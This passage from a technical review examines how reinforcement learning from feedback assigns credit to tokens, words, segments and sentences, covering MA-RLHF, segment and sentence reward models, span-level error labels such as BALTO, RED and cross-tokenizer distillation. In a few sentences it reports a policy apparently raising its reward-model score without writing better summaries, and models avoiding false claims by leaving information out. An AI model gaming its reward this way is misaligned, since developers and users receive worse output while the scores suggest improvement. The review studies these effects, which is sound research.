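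Explicit token weights can make credit depend on the token count again. In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) compares several schemes in which the weights of a response's tokens add up to 1. One sets each weight in proportion to surprisal, the negative logarithm of the token's probability. Surprisals add up under the chain rule, so splitting a word leaves its total surprisal unchanged. But spreading that surprisal over several tokens reduces the weight on the word's gradient. For example, the gradient of a one-token word with a surprisal of 3 gets a weight proportional to 3, but if the word is split into three equally surprising tokens, each part of that gradient gets a weight proportional to 1.

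Lafuente-Mercado focuses on LoRA, whose add-on matrices can change the model only slightly. As a result, credit weights based on the model's output probabilities either become nearly uniform or concentrate on a few irrelevant positions. ARCA instead measures how far the add-on matrices shift the model's internal state at each token and gives more credit to tokens with larger shifts. In a small test with Qwen3-1.7B, the resulting weights avoided both problems, but accuracy was only competitive with the simpler methods.

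### Does the first piece of a word carry the decision?

Roitman holds that a model selects a word at its first token and that the remaining tokens follow almost automatically. The low entropy that Wang and colleagues found for word suffixes supports this. If this were true of every word, much of the preceding arithmetic would matter less, because the first token would have nearly all of the word's log-ratio and PPO would clip a split word much as it clips a whole one. But the remaining tokens would still count in division by length and decay over distance.

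Wang and colleagues ranked vocabulary entries by their average entropy rather than comparing the first and later pieces of the same words. Whether the first piece of a word determines the rest depends on how many continuations it leaves open. A distinctive fragment of a long technical term may leave only one, while a common prefix such as "un" leaves hundreds.

Numbers are the clearest counterexample. Suppose a policy assigns 90% probability to an event being in the 1500s and 10% to the 1600s, with eight years equally likely within each century. If the tokenizer splits years into two pairs of digits, the first piece has an entropy of 0.33 nats and the second 2.08, so 86% of the uncertainty is in the second piece. The first piece carries even less information with cl100k_base, which encodes the year in the Swedish Navy sentence as a bare space, then "162", then "5". The space indicates only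 that a number is coming, and the error begins at "162".

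## Does training work better when words, phrases or segments are the unit?

When a tokenizer splits the year 1625 into a space, "162" and "5", none of these tokens is a good unit to reward or penalize for a wrong date. Researchers have tried grouping tokens into larger units, such as runs of five tokens, phrases, sentences and whole responses. Some methods change what the reinforcement learning algorithm treats as one decision and leave the reward unchanged. Others train the reward model to score smaller pieces of text. Both approaches have outperformed token-by-token training, but the evidence that units should follow linguistic boundaries comes mainly from the work on reward models.

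### Grouping tokens into macro actions

Chai and colleagues first posted MA-RLHF in October 2024. It uses macro actions, an idea from older reinforcement learning work in which an agent commits to several moves as a single decision. Their motivating example is "Big Apple", which means New York City. A method that treats "Big" and "Apple" as separate decisions loses the meaning the words have together. They describe grouping tokens this way as "reversing tokenization", because it rebuilds larger units of language from subword pieces.

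The groups exist only during the training update, and the model still writes one token at a time from its usual vocabulary. Adding every possible group to the vocabulary would be impractical, since GPT-2's 50,257 entries allow about $3 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of five tokens. Even much shorter lists can hurt performance. *Meta-learning how to Share Credit among Macro-Actions* (2025) found that an agent playing video games got much worse as it was given more ready-made sequences of moves as extra choices.

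An update in MA-RLHF has four steps before the usual PPO objective:

1. The policy writes a response, and a rule divides its tokens into groups.
2. Each group's reward is the sum of the rewards at its tokens. The reward model's score arrives with the last group, so the earlier groups have only their KL penalties.
3. Each group's value is the average of the value model's predictions at its tokens.
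4. Generalized advantage estimation runs over groups instead of tokens, and every token receives the advantage of its group.

In the published objective, PPO then clips the ratio of the group's new joint probability to its old one:

$$\rho_\omega = \prod_{t \in \omega} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

where $\omega$ is the group. If a group consists of one word, the word reaches the clipping limit at the same point however many tokens it has. The price is a tight limit on each token. If five tokens rise equally and the group's ratio may not exceed 1.2, each token can rise by only 3.7%.

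The code in the paper's appendix instead computes a ratio for each token and clips each ratio separately, so the tokens of a group share only their advantage. If the experiments ran on this code, joint probabilities did not affect the results, and the probability of a word with more tokens could still change faster before clipping stopped it.

MA-RLHF is ordinary PPO when the group length, $n$, is one token. When the whole response is one group, there is one decision and one advantage, much as in REINFORCE or GRPO. Lafuente-Mercado places MA-RLHF alongside GSPO because both change the unit of optimization instead of redesigning the reward.

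### How much MA-RLHF improved

Chai and colleagues compared MA-RLHF with ordinary PPO on Google's Gemma models, using tasks that included summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and replying as a helpful and harmless assistant (Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset). The table shows average reward-model scores and how often GPT-4 and human raters preferred MA-RLHF's output.

| Task and model size | PPO score | MA-RLHF score | GPT-4 win rate | Human win rate |
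|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 2 billion | 0.84 | 1.41 | 78% | 74% |
| TL;DR, 7 billion | 1.90 | 2.47 | 86% | 69% |
| HH-RLHF, 2 billion | 1.31 | 1.55 | 58% | 52% |
| HH-RLHF, 7 billion | 1.05 | 1.24 | 72% | 56% |

The TL;DR score rose by the same 0.57 at both model sizes. The paper reports these gains as 68% and 30%, but Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the percentages mean little. The smaller model also took only about 1,700 updates to reach the score that PPO reached after 3,700, and Chai and colleagues report a general speed-up of 1.7 to 2 times.

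The human win rates come from only 50 comparisons for each model. The 95% interval for the 74% win rate runs from about 60% to 84%, so the preference for the new summaries is probably real but its size is uncertain. The dialogue gains were much smaller. Raters could declare a tie, so a model with a 52% win rate may have lost fewer than 48% of its comparisons. Even allowing for ties, GPT-4's 72% win rate for the larger model looks generous next to the raters' 56%. On TL;DR, GPT-4 and the raters agreed on only 58% of the comparisons for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one.

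Programming gives firmer evidence, because answers can be checked with unit tests. Of 5,000 test problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.48% at the first attempt, up from 6.98%. The smaller model improved from 4.92% to 5.45%, which could be chance.

In one of the summary comparisons, MA-RLHF training of the 7-billion-parameter model was unstable with a KL coefficient of 0.05, so Chai and colleagues lowered it to 0.01. This change alone could raise the reward score. But they report no such change for the smaller model, whose score rose just as much, so the weaker KL penalty is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

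### Does MA-RLHF reverse tokenization?

If MA-RLHF worked by rebuilding words and phrases, groups that follow the language should beat groups that ignore it. Chai and colleagues tried four grouping rules:

- **Fixed:** every group has the same number of tokens, usually five.
- **Random:** group lengths come from a shuffled list of 2s, 3s, 5s and 10s.
- **Parsing:** a grammatical analysis divides the response into phrases of fewer than five tokens.
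- **Perplexity:** a new group starts whenever a token makes the response so far less predictable.

Fixed and random groups can split a word or number. In GPT-2's tokenization of the Swedish Navy sentence, random groups of two and then five tokens would separate "␣16" from "25". Fixed groups of five happen to keep 1625 together, but adding three one-token words to the start of the sentence would split it.

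On TL;DR, these arbitrary groups did best, but nearly all of the gain over ordinary PPO came from grouping tokens at all. Fixed groups scored 1.40, parsing 1.37 and perplexity 1.27, against 0.83 for PPO in the same experiments. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the fixed and parsed versions each beat PPO 78% of the time. Random groups got GPT-4's highest ratings for relevance, coherence and consistency.

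Parsing beat fixed groups on the other tasks, by 1.64 to 1.55 on HH-RLHF and by 5.56% to 5.45% in programming. It did so even though the parser and the model used different tokenizers, and training fell back on ordinary PPO whenever their tokens did not match. Meaningful boundaries may therefore help a little, but the benefit was small compared with that of grouping.

The shorter sequence of decisions explains more of the improvement. The decay $\lambda$ was 0.95 in these runs, and the preferred summaries in TL;DR average 35 tokens. For a summary of that length, plus the end-of-text token, the final residual reaches the first token with weight $0.95^{35} = 0.17$ under ordinary PPO. With groups of five tokens, there are only seven steps and the weight is 0.70. If the whole response is one group, the weight is 1, and this grouping did get the highest reward score on TL;DR. Chai and colleagues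 also say the shorter sequence makes the updates less noisy.

If the decay is the main problem, raising $\lambda$ is a simpler remedy than grouping tokens. Ordinary PPO with $\lambda = 0.99$ would give the first token a weight of $0.99^{35}$, which is also 0.70. That run would separate the effect of distance from the effect of grouping, but Chai and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.95 throughout. The closest thing to such a test comes from Wen and colleagues, whose agents did well when the discount inside each action was removed but every token kept its own value.

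Distance cannot fully explain the results, however. RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE that also treats the response as a single decision, scored 0.81 on TL;DR, no better than PPO. RLOO has no value model and here compares each response with three others to the same prompt, so the way an algorithm estimates advantages also matters. Whole-response groups got the highest reward score on TL;DR, but GPT-4 rated the summaries from groups of five higher. This suggests that the model trained with whole-response groups partly learned to raise the reward score without writing better summaries. On HH-RLHF, groups of ten got the highest reward score.

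With groups of a fixed number of tokens, the calculation also still depends on the token count. The earlier example response has 20 tokens under tokenizer A and 27 under tokenizer B, so with the end-of-text token it forms five groups under A and six under B. The last residual reaches the first token with a weight of 0.81 under A and 0.77 under B, compared with 0.36 and 0.25 in ordinary PPO. This grouping shrinks the difference between the tokenizers, but groups with a fixed number of words would remove it, and could more accurately be said to reverse tokenization.

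### Giving each segment its own reward

MA-RLHF still starts from one score for the whole response. Yin and colleagues instead trained a reward model to score each segment. A token starts a new segment if the fine-tuned model's uncertainty at that position, measured as entropy, is above 1.75. If that figure is in nats, as is usual, it corresponds to choosing among about six equally likely tokens. The later tokens of a word or set phrase usually have low entropy, so most boundaries should fall between phrases. The best-performing cutoffs gave segments of about three to seven words on average.

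This rule can fail on numbers. In the earlier example, where the policy predicts the century with fairly high confidence but not the year, the second pair of digits has an entropy of 2.08 nats, so the rule would start a new segment in the middle of the date.

Nobody labels the segments by hand. The reward model learns from ordinary comparisons of whole responses, with the average of the segment rewards standing in for the score of the response:

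$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is segment $t$, $s_t$ is the text before it and $T$ is the number of segments. Suppose the preferred response has segments with rewards 1, 3 and 2, and the rejected one has 1, 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 2 and 1, and the Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.31$. Taking an average rather than a sum keeps a response from winning merely because it has more segments.

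Segment rewards need rescaling before PPO can use them, and the right scale depends on the segment's position in the response. Openings such as greetings tend to get low rewards because they contain little information. Subtracting the same mean from every segment's reward would make openings look like mistakes, and the policy would learn to drop them. Yin and colleagues therefore estimate the mean and standard deviation for each position as linear functions of the logarithm of the fraction of the response completed.

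The last step divides a segment's reward equally among its tokens. A reward of 0.6 becomes 0.2 for each of three tokens or 0.1 for each of six, so the total does not depend on how many tokens the segment is split into. Giving the full 0.6 to each token would make the totals 1.8 and 3.6, so segments split into more tokens would get more reward. PPO then runs token by token as usual.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on Phi3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answers over a reference model's on 805 prompts, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard makes the same comparison on 500 harder prompts, here without the correction.

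| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Characters per AlpacaEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 18.89 | 25.1 | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 1,940 |
| Segment, scored by a whole-response reward model | 14.39 | 11.1 | 691 |
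| Whole response, scored by the segment reward model | 27.15 | 30.9 | 2,079 |

Segments scored highest on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but smaller units did not always score higher. Tokens scored slightly higher than whole responses on AlpacaEval and much lower on Arena-Hard. With two other base models, tokens beat whole responses on both benchmarks and segments beat tokens. On Llama 3 8B, the AlpacaEval scores were 21.20 for whole responses, 23.84 for tokens and 25.11 for segments. The 1.3-point gap between segments and tokens could be chance with 805 prompts, though the Arena-Hard gap is larger, at 4.4 points.

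In a test on school-level mathematics, token rewards raised Phi3-mini's accuracy the most, from 81.6% to 87.3%. Segment rewards raised it to 86.7%, and whole-response rewards lowered it to 77.8%.

The last row of the table shows that the gain from segments comes from feedback throughout the response. When the segment reward model gave only one score per response, the policy did no better than with an ordinary reward model.

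The results for segments depended on how their rewards were scaled and distributed across tokens. Using a single scale for all positions, or not rescaling at all, lowered the AlpacaEval score for segments to between 17 and 20, well below that of whole responses. Repeating a segment's full reward at every token gave 26.34 on AlpacaEval and 23.0 on Arena-Hard, with short answers. Giving the full reward to one token and zero to the segment's other tokens gave 25.98 and 39.1, the highest Arena-Hard score of all, but also produced the longest answers.

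### Uneven rewards inside a word

In one example from Yin and colleagues, an answer about Buddhism, the token-level model gave high rewards to only parts of the words "Truths", "meditation", "compassion" and "achieving". In another, a repetitive answer about earthquakes, it still rewarded tokens in the second repeat, while the segment-level model gave the repeated sentences consistently low scores.

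These two examples are hand-picked, and an uneven reward inside a word is not always a mistake. If the first piece determines the word, it should get most of the credit. But human comparisons often don't show how to divide the reward between pieces. Suppose a word has two pieces and the second always follows the first. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as 0.1 and 0.9, so both splits give the same average for the response. The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore also the same, and it gives no basis for choosing between them in training.

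How the reward is divided among a word's tokens matters less with a good value model, as was true of the decay over distance. With a poor one, the policy may learn from differences between tokens that have no basis in the human judgments. Giving each token in a segment an equal share avoids these differences, provided no segment boundary falls inside the word.

### Why a whole-response reward model fails on fragments

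Yin and colleagues tested the convenient option of training a reward model on whole responses, as developers already do, and reading its score at the end of every segment. This made Phi3-mini worse than before training, at 14.39% and 11.1%, and its answers were about a third as long as those from whole-response training.

One likely cause is that the reward model learned only from complete answers, so it has little basis for scoring a fragment such as "The Swedish navy was founded in". Another likely cause is that its score at any point covers all the text so far, not just the latest segment, so adding up the scores counts the opening again at every later boundary. If most of the partial scores were negative, stopping early would give the highest total, which could explain the short answers.

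Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, provide a way to tell the causes apart. They define the reward of a sentence $c_i$ as the change in the model's score between its start and its end:

$$\hat r(c_i) = r(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

A sentence's reward can be the change in score when that sentence is added. If the score is 0.5 after the first sentence and 0.9 after the second, the second sentence earns 0.4. Qiu and colleagues used this method with a reward model trained on whole responses, but a policy trained with their own sentence-level model beat the resulting policy in 76.5% of comparisons. This method counts no sentence twice, so the main problem is more likely that the reward model was not trained on unfinished answers.

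Training a sentence-level model on whole-response labels can amount to training a whole-response model. The sentence-level model scores each sentence by the difference between the score of the text up to the end of that sentence and the score of the text before it. If all these differences have equal weight, the intermediate scores cancel when added up, leaving only the score of the complete response minus the score of the bare prompt. Qiu and colleagues tried this version, and it matched their whole-response model's accuracy of 78.0%. When used to reward sentences, it won only 24.8% of comparisons against their full method, which gives each sentence a learned weight. This weight is meant to be larger when the text up to that sentence is close in meaning to the finished response.

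### How well sentences work

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the sentence-level model averaged 80.7%, compared with 78.0% for the whole-response model and 76.4% for a token-level model. Most of its lead over the whole-response model came from reasoning problems, where it scored 88.9% and the whole-response model scored 81.8%. In the safety category, the sentence-level and whole-response models both scored 77%, while the token-level model scored 70.7%.

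The gain was less clear when Qiu and colleagues used the reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained on sentence-level rewards won 58.5% of comparisons with the one trained on whole-response rewards, but only 51.4% after correction for length. Against the policy trained on token-level rewards, it won 62.8% after the same correction. A simpler sentence-level model, without the differences and learned weights, did worse than the whole-response model.

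This agrees better with Yin and colleagues' results than it may seem, because their sentence-level policy also wrote long answers and fell slightly behind the whole-response policy after correction for length. Yin and colleagues split the text at punctuation marks, including commas and colons, whereas Qiu and colleagues used a trained model to find sentence boundaries. When Qiu and colleagues replaced that model with a smaller, less accurate version, the new policy won 39% of comparisons with the original policy.

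Boundaries matter much more in a sentence-level reward model than in MA-RLHF. In MA-RLHF, a badly placed boundary changes which tokens share an advantage and how many steps separate them from the final score. In a sentence-level reward model, it also changes which text the model has to score, and half a sentence is hard to judge. A sentence can end in the middle of a token, so Qiu and colleagues give the sentence's reward to the token that contains its last character.

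### Shared advantages for agents

Much of the work from 2026 applies the idea to agents, where the environment already defines a unit, the action. *RELACE* (2026) adds the advantage for the whole episode to the advantage for a single action, and gives the sum to every token of that action. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge model to pick out a stretch of actions that may have been decisive. The method then runs the task onwards from the start of the stretch and from its end. If the outcomes are better from the end than from the start, every token in the stretch gets the same bonus.

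Both methods compute PPO's probability ratio separately for each token, as the MA-RLHF code does, so clipping still depends on token count. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives every token in an action the same advantage, and its standard objective divides by the number of tokens in the action, as GRPO divides by the number in the whole response.

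Units can also be much longer than a phrase. *GPG* (2025) marks certain tokens in a response and treats everything after each mark as one macro action. It samples several continuations from the mark and compares their rewards to estimate how good the text up to that point was. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) starts with the reward for the whole response and divides it first among sentences, then among tokens. Both methods extend the idea of larger units, but neither repeats the MA-RLHF experiment.

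### What a test of the tokenizer would need

None of these studies changes only the tokenizer. In MA-RLHF, longer groups also change how many steps separate an action from its reward and how the algorithm computes values. Yin and colleagues trained a different reward model for each unit and let PPO's value model change slightly more per update with segments and tokens (a clipping limit of 0.25) than with whole responses (0.2). Qiu and colleagues' sentence model has learned weights that the whole-response model lacks.

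A cleaner experiment would encode the same responses with two tokenizers, keeping the reward model and the character positions of the group boundaries fixed. An easier check would be to see where larger units help most. If they help because they correct problems caused by tokenization, their advantage over single tokens should be greatest for text that the tokenizer splits finely, such as rare words, long numbers and many languages other than English. Chai, Yin, Qiu and their colleagues break their results down by task, which cannot show whether this is true.

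## How is a judgment of a span or response divided among its tokens?

Suppose a fact-checker marks the year in "The Swedish navy was founded in 1625." An annotation tool records that the marked text starts at character 32, counting from zero, and ends just before character 36. Training can't use these positions directly because a policy assigns probabilities to tokens. A rule has to convert the mark into a number for each token, and different rules produce different rewards from the same mark. Developers face a similar choice when a reward model gives one score for a whole response, or when the feedback comes from a model with a different tokenizer.

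### From character positions to tokens

The conversion starts with the characters that each token covers, which many tokenizer libraries can return along with the tokens.

| Tokenizer | Token | Characters | Part of the token inside the mark (32 to 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ␣in | 28 to 31 | none |
| GPT-2 | ␣16 | 31 to 34 | 2 of 3 characters |
| GPT-2 | 25 | 34 to 36 | all |
| cl100k_base | ␣ | 31 to 32 | none |
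| cl100k_base | 162 | 32 to 35 | all |
| cl100k_base | 5 | 35 to 36 | all |

A token overlaps the mark if it starts before the mark ends and ends after the mark starts. GPT-2's "␣16" crosses the mark's left edge because it includes the space before the year. Selecting every overlapping token therefore covers the year plus that space. Selecting only tokens entirely inside the mark leaves just "25" and misses "␣16", the token at which the date became wrong. The easiest fix is to ignore spaces when measuring overlap.

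That repair doesn't help when the edge falls inside a word. If a single token covers "harmless" and a person marks only "less", the whole word gets the label or none of it does. Conversely, a tokenizer that starts from bytes may split one rare character, such as an emoji, into several tokens.

### Copying, averaging and splitting a label

Suppose the mark on the year is −1. The table compares five ways of passing that mark on to the tokens, and adds a third tokenizer that gives every digit its own token. Totals are in brackets.

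| Rule | ␣16 / 25 | 162 / 5 | 1 / 6 / 2 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy −1 to every overlapping token | −1, −1 (−2) | −1, −1 (−2) | −1 each (−4) |
| Average over the token's characters, marked ones counting −1 and others 0 | −0.67, −1 (−1.67) | −1, −1 (−2) | −1 each (−4) |
| Split evenly between tokens | −0.5, −0.5 (−1) | −0.5, −0.5 (−1) | −0.25 each (−1) |
| Split by marked characters | −0.5, −0.5 (−1) | −0.75, −0.25 (−1) | −0.25 each (−1) |
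| Give everything to the last token | 0, −1 (−1) | 0, −1 (−1) | 0, 0, 0, −1 (−1) |

As with segment rewards, if a span's score is copied to each of its tokens, the total penalty for the same false year is twice as large when the year has four tokens instead of two. Whether this affects training depends on whether the copied scores are rewards or advantages.

Without decay, the algorithm credits each token with the sum of the rewards from its position onwards. Copying the reward to every token therefore gives the first digit −4 in the right-hand column and the first piece −2 under GPT-2's tokenizer. Splitting the reward evenly keeps the total at −1 but credits the four digits with −1, −0.75, −0.5 and −0.25. Putting the whole reward on the last token credits all four digits with −1.

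An advantage multiplies a token's gradient directly, and the algorithm does not add it to later ones. Copying an advantage of −1 to every token of the year gives

$$-\sum_{t \in \text{year}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{year} \mid \text{text before it})$$

for any number of tokens, by the same chain-rule argument that applies to whole responses. Splitting the advantage into four quarters would divide this gradient by four. In the plain-sum case, then, a developer who wants the token count to make no difference should copy advantages but not rewards.

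### Why early span feedback moved to sentences

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used the last-token rule in an early system based on marked errors. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, unsupported facts and missing information in answers that a small model had written from reference passages.

Wu, Hu and colleagues had two people annotate each of 300 answers. The annotators seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, and an extra space in a token is minor compared with that disagreement. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained an unsupported fact, and on whether a shorter stretch between commas or semicolons was irrelevant. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to score sentences for factual errors, one to score the shorter stretches for relevance, and one to score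 whole answers for completeness. They assigned each score to the last token of the text it covered.

The resulting models made fewer errors of every kind than models trained on ordinary preferences, though both types of feedback took annotators about six minutes per question. In a separate toxicity experiment, each sentence's reward was how much adding it lowered an automatic toxicity score. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one score per response, and 0.081 after training with one score per sentence.

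### Penalizing only the false part of a claim

Newer systems use language models to find the errors, which makes much finer labels practical. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer from supplied documents without adding unsupported facts. A judge model extracts each checkable claim, compares it with the document and looks for the smallest part responsible for any error. If the percentage in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" is wrong, the judge marks only "11.4%".

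Each false token gets an advantage of −1. Each token in a supported claim gets $N^-/N^+$, where $N^-$ and $N^+$ are the numbers of false and supported tokens, and all other tokens get 0. With two false tokens and eight supported ones, every supported token gets +0.25, so the advantages add up to zero. An answer without false claims causes no update, which removes the incentive to pad answers with safe facts.

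Because the −1 given to each false token is an advantage, copying it across more tokens does not alone increase the penalty on a number. The token count still affects the update because BALTO uses the ratio $N^-/N^+$ and divides by $N^- + N^+$. Suppose another tokenizer splits the same false number into four tokens instead of two, while the supported text still has eight. The weight on the number's log-probability shrinks from −0.100 to −0.083, and the weight on the supported text grows from 0.025 to 0.042. Training then discourages the error less and reinforces the supported text more, even though the text and the verdict are the same. Li, Guo and colleagues did not test other tokenizers on the same responses.

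Experiments with BALTO, which penalizes the wrong part of a false claim rather than the whole claim, show why precise labels matter. On a financial benchmark, an average of 2.8% of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers were false, so a penalty on the whole answer would fall mostly on correct text. Nearly 95% of groups of eight answers included at least one with an error. BALTO raised the share of answers without false claims from 34.6% to 92.5% and scored 57.9% for informativeness. GRPO with one pass-or-fail reward per answer reached 90.2%, but scored 39.1% for informativeness. When BALTO penalized the whole false claim, its scores fell to 82.4% and 46.8%.

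Marking too many tokens as false also lowered performance more than marking too few. Li, Guo and colleagues multiply the two scores to get a combined score, which was 53.6% for BALTO. It fell to 48.7% when they left 20% of the false tokens unmarked, and to 33.2% when they marked 20% of the supported tokens as false. But there are far more supported tokens than false ones, so the second change made many more labels wrong.

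Even with precise labels, models can avoid errors by leaving things out. After BALTO training, the smaller Qwen3-4B's combined score fell on two of the three benchmarks, including a drop from 57.1% to 37.3% on the financial one.

Span labels can also come from inside a model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes small classifiers, called probes, that are trained on a frozen copy of the model to locate factual claims and predict whether each is supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro provides the training labels by checking the claims with web search. The probes then supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

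In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people mark the spans they like and dislike and explain why, and the model rewrites the disliked spans one at a time from left to right. Each rewrite gives a preference pair of two complete responses, so the method needs no token labels. The text before the edit is identical in both responses, so its log-probability cancels as long as it is also tokenized the same way. The method outperformed training on ordinary comparisons of two answers.

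### Rewarding the change in a score

Most preference data contain no marked spans. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RED*, get token rewards from an ordinary reward model by reading its score after every token. A token's reward is the change in score when it is added:

$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_1, \dots, y_t) - r(x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Qiu and colleagues used the same difference for sentences. When applied to tokens, it can divide the judgment of a word strangely, for example if a response describes a chemical as "harmless" and the tokenizer splits the word into "harm" and "less".

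| Text so far | Score | Reward for the latest token |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before the word | 0.2 | |
| … harm | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| … harmless | 0.6 | +1.4 |

The word as a whole gets a reward of +0.4, but its first token gets −1.0. The score of −0.8 is for a fragment that no reader will see, and reward models designed to score whole responses are unreliable on fragments.

This does no lasting harm if the algorithm adds up all later rewards without decay. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sum from token $t$ onwards is

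$$\sum_{k \ge t} \tilde r_k = r(x,y) - r(x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the response ends after "harmless", "harm" is credited with 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and "less" with 0.6 − (−0.8) = 1.4. Without RED, both would get the final score of 0.6. The amount subtracted depends only on the text before the token, so it is the same for every token the policy could have chosen there, and REINFORCE can subtract any such baseline without changing the average update. So the odd score after "harm" adds noise but does not teach the policy to avoid the word.

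The cancellation fails if a method uses token rewards directly as advantages. Suppose the policy gives "harm" a probability of 0.1 and then continues with "less" 99% of the time. A token's logit changes in proportion to $A(1-p)$, which is −1.0 × 0.9 = −0.9 for "harm" and only 1.4 × 0.01 = 0.014 for "less". Training would make "harmless" rarer even though the word raised the score.

Decay causes a milder version of this problem. With a decay of 0.95 and a value model that predicts zero everywhere, "harm" gets a credit of −1.0 + 0.95 × 1.4 = +0.33, which still has the right sign. But if the +1.4 came seven tokens later, as it might in a sentence that mentions a danger and then denies it, the credit would be slightly negative. A good value model prevents this by predicting, right after "harm", that a reward of 1.4 is still to come. Another solution is to read the score only at the ends of words,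 which gives "harmless" a single reward of +0.4.

Li, Li and colleagues prove that RED leaves the best policy unchanged, using a known result about rewards that are differences of a score. They add up rewards without a discount. With a discount $\gamma$ on every token, the known result requires the old score to be subtracted from $\gamma$ times the new one, so RED's simpler difference would lose the guarantee. They also added random noise to every token's reward and corrected the last reward to keep the total the same. PPO still did better than with a single reward at the end, which suggests that errors in dividing the reward matter less when the total is right.

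RED raised PPO's reward-model scores on a question-answering dataset with all three base models, but the benefit was less clear when GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the untrained policy. RED increased the margin of wins over losses from 2 to 39 percentage points for the original LLaMA but only from 12.5 to 13 for Llama 3, and it reduced the margin from 6.5 to 5 for Qwen2.5. On summaries, RED widened the margin for LLaMA and Qwen2.5 but not for Llama 3.

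Results on safety data also varied with the algorithm. With one way of combining helpfulness and harmlessness scores, RED raised the share of LLaMA's responses that a cost model rated safe from 50% to 55% under PPO. Under RLOO, RED lowered the share from 44% to 37% while the helpfulness score rose.

### Removing one token from a finished response

Reading the score after "harm" is risky because the reward model has not yet seen "less". Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, instead start from the finished text. They define a token's influence as the drop in reward when a neutral filler replaces that token and everything else stays in place:

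$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^{\top} (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

Here $E$ is the list of embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens inside the reward model), $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $e_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the filler. The exact version needs a separate run of the reward model for every token. The approximation on the right treats the reward as linear near the actual text and needs only one forward and one backward pass.

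These influences may not add up to the word's contribution. Suppose that replacing "harm" lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.1, and replacing "less" lowers it to −0.8. The influences are 0.5 and 1.4, a total of 1.9, although the whole word raised the score by only 0.4. Each piece gets credit for most of the meaning because both are necessary for it.

The method therefore turns the influences into shares before using them:

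$$R_i = R + \omega R \, \frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_j e^{I_j}}$$

Wu, Tan and colleagues write that the token rewards add up to the original reward $R$, but the total for $N$ tokens is $(N + \omega)R$, because each token receives the full $R$ plus a share of $\omega R$. With $R = 1$ and their default $\omega$ of 0.6, the same text totals 20.6 if it is split into 20 tokens and 27.6 if it is split into 27. This inflation is less serious than it looks, because they add each token's reward $R_i$ to its advantage in GRPO and do not sum the rewards over the response. The shares are also always positive. If $R$ is positive, a token that lowered the score gets a smaller bonus but no penalty, and if $R$ were negative, the most helpful tokens would get the largest penalties.

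The rewards here come from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. In an ablation on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 48.0% with a reward for the final answer alone, 50.6% with step rewards added, and 53.8% with token rewards added instead. Just over half of the 5.8-point improvement came from dividing the reward among tokens. The choice of filler mattered about as much. Accuracy was 53.8% with the model's padding token, which normally fills unused positions, and 50.3% with its end-of-text token.

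### When teacher and student split text differently

Feedback can also come from a stronger model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model calculates the probability of each token. The token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so training raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. This subtraction only makes sense if both models have the same tokens. *CAST* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.3% of the entries in Qwen3-8B's vocabulary have a match in Mistral 7B's, while 72.3% have one in Llama 3.1 8B's. Even when two tokenizers share the pieces of a word, they can split it differently.

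Jung and Kim (2025), in *TITOK*, give explicit rules for carrying token labels across. They transfer what a LoRA adapter has learned from one model to another by training the new model only on the tokens whose probability the adapter raised most. When the tokenizers differ, two pointers move through the two token sequences until the text matches, and a rule then transfers the labels:

| Source tokens | Target tokens | Rule |
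|---|---|---|
| One | One | Copy the label |
| One | Several | Repeat the label on each |
| Several | One | Average the labels |
| Several | Several | Average, then repeat |

Suppose "hug" has label 1 and "s" has label 0. If the target tokenizer keeps "hugs" as one token, that token gets 0.5. If it splits the word into "h", "ug" and "s", the tokens get 1, 1 and 0. Repeating a label would inflate the total if the labels were rewards, but they are only used to select tokens for training. A final step keeps the target tokens with the highest labels, up to a fixed percentage of all target tokens.

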